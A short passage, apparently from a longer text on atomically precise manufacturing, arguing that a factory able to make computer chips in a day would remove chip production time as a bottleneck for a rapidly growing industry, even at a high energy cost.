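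The comparison is very different for computer chips, which weigh little but take so long to make that they could hold back an industry doubling every few weeks. An APM factory that made a chip in a day would almost eliminate this problem, even if it used far more energy per kilogram than a steelworks.
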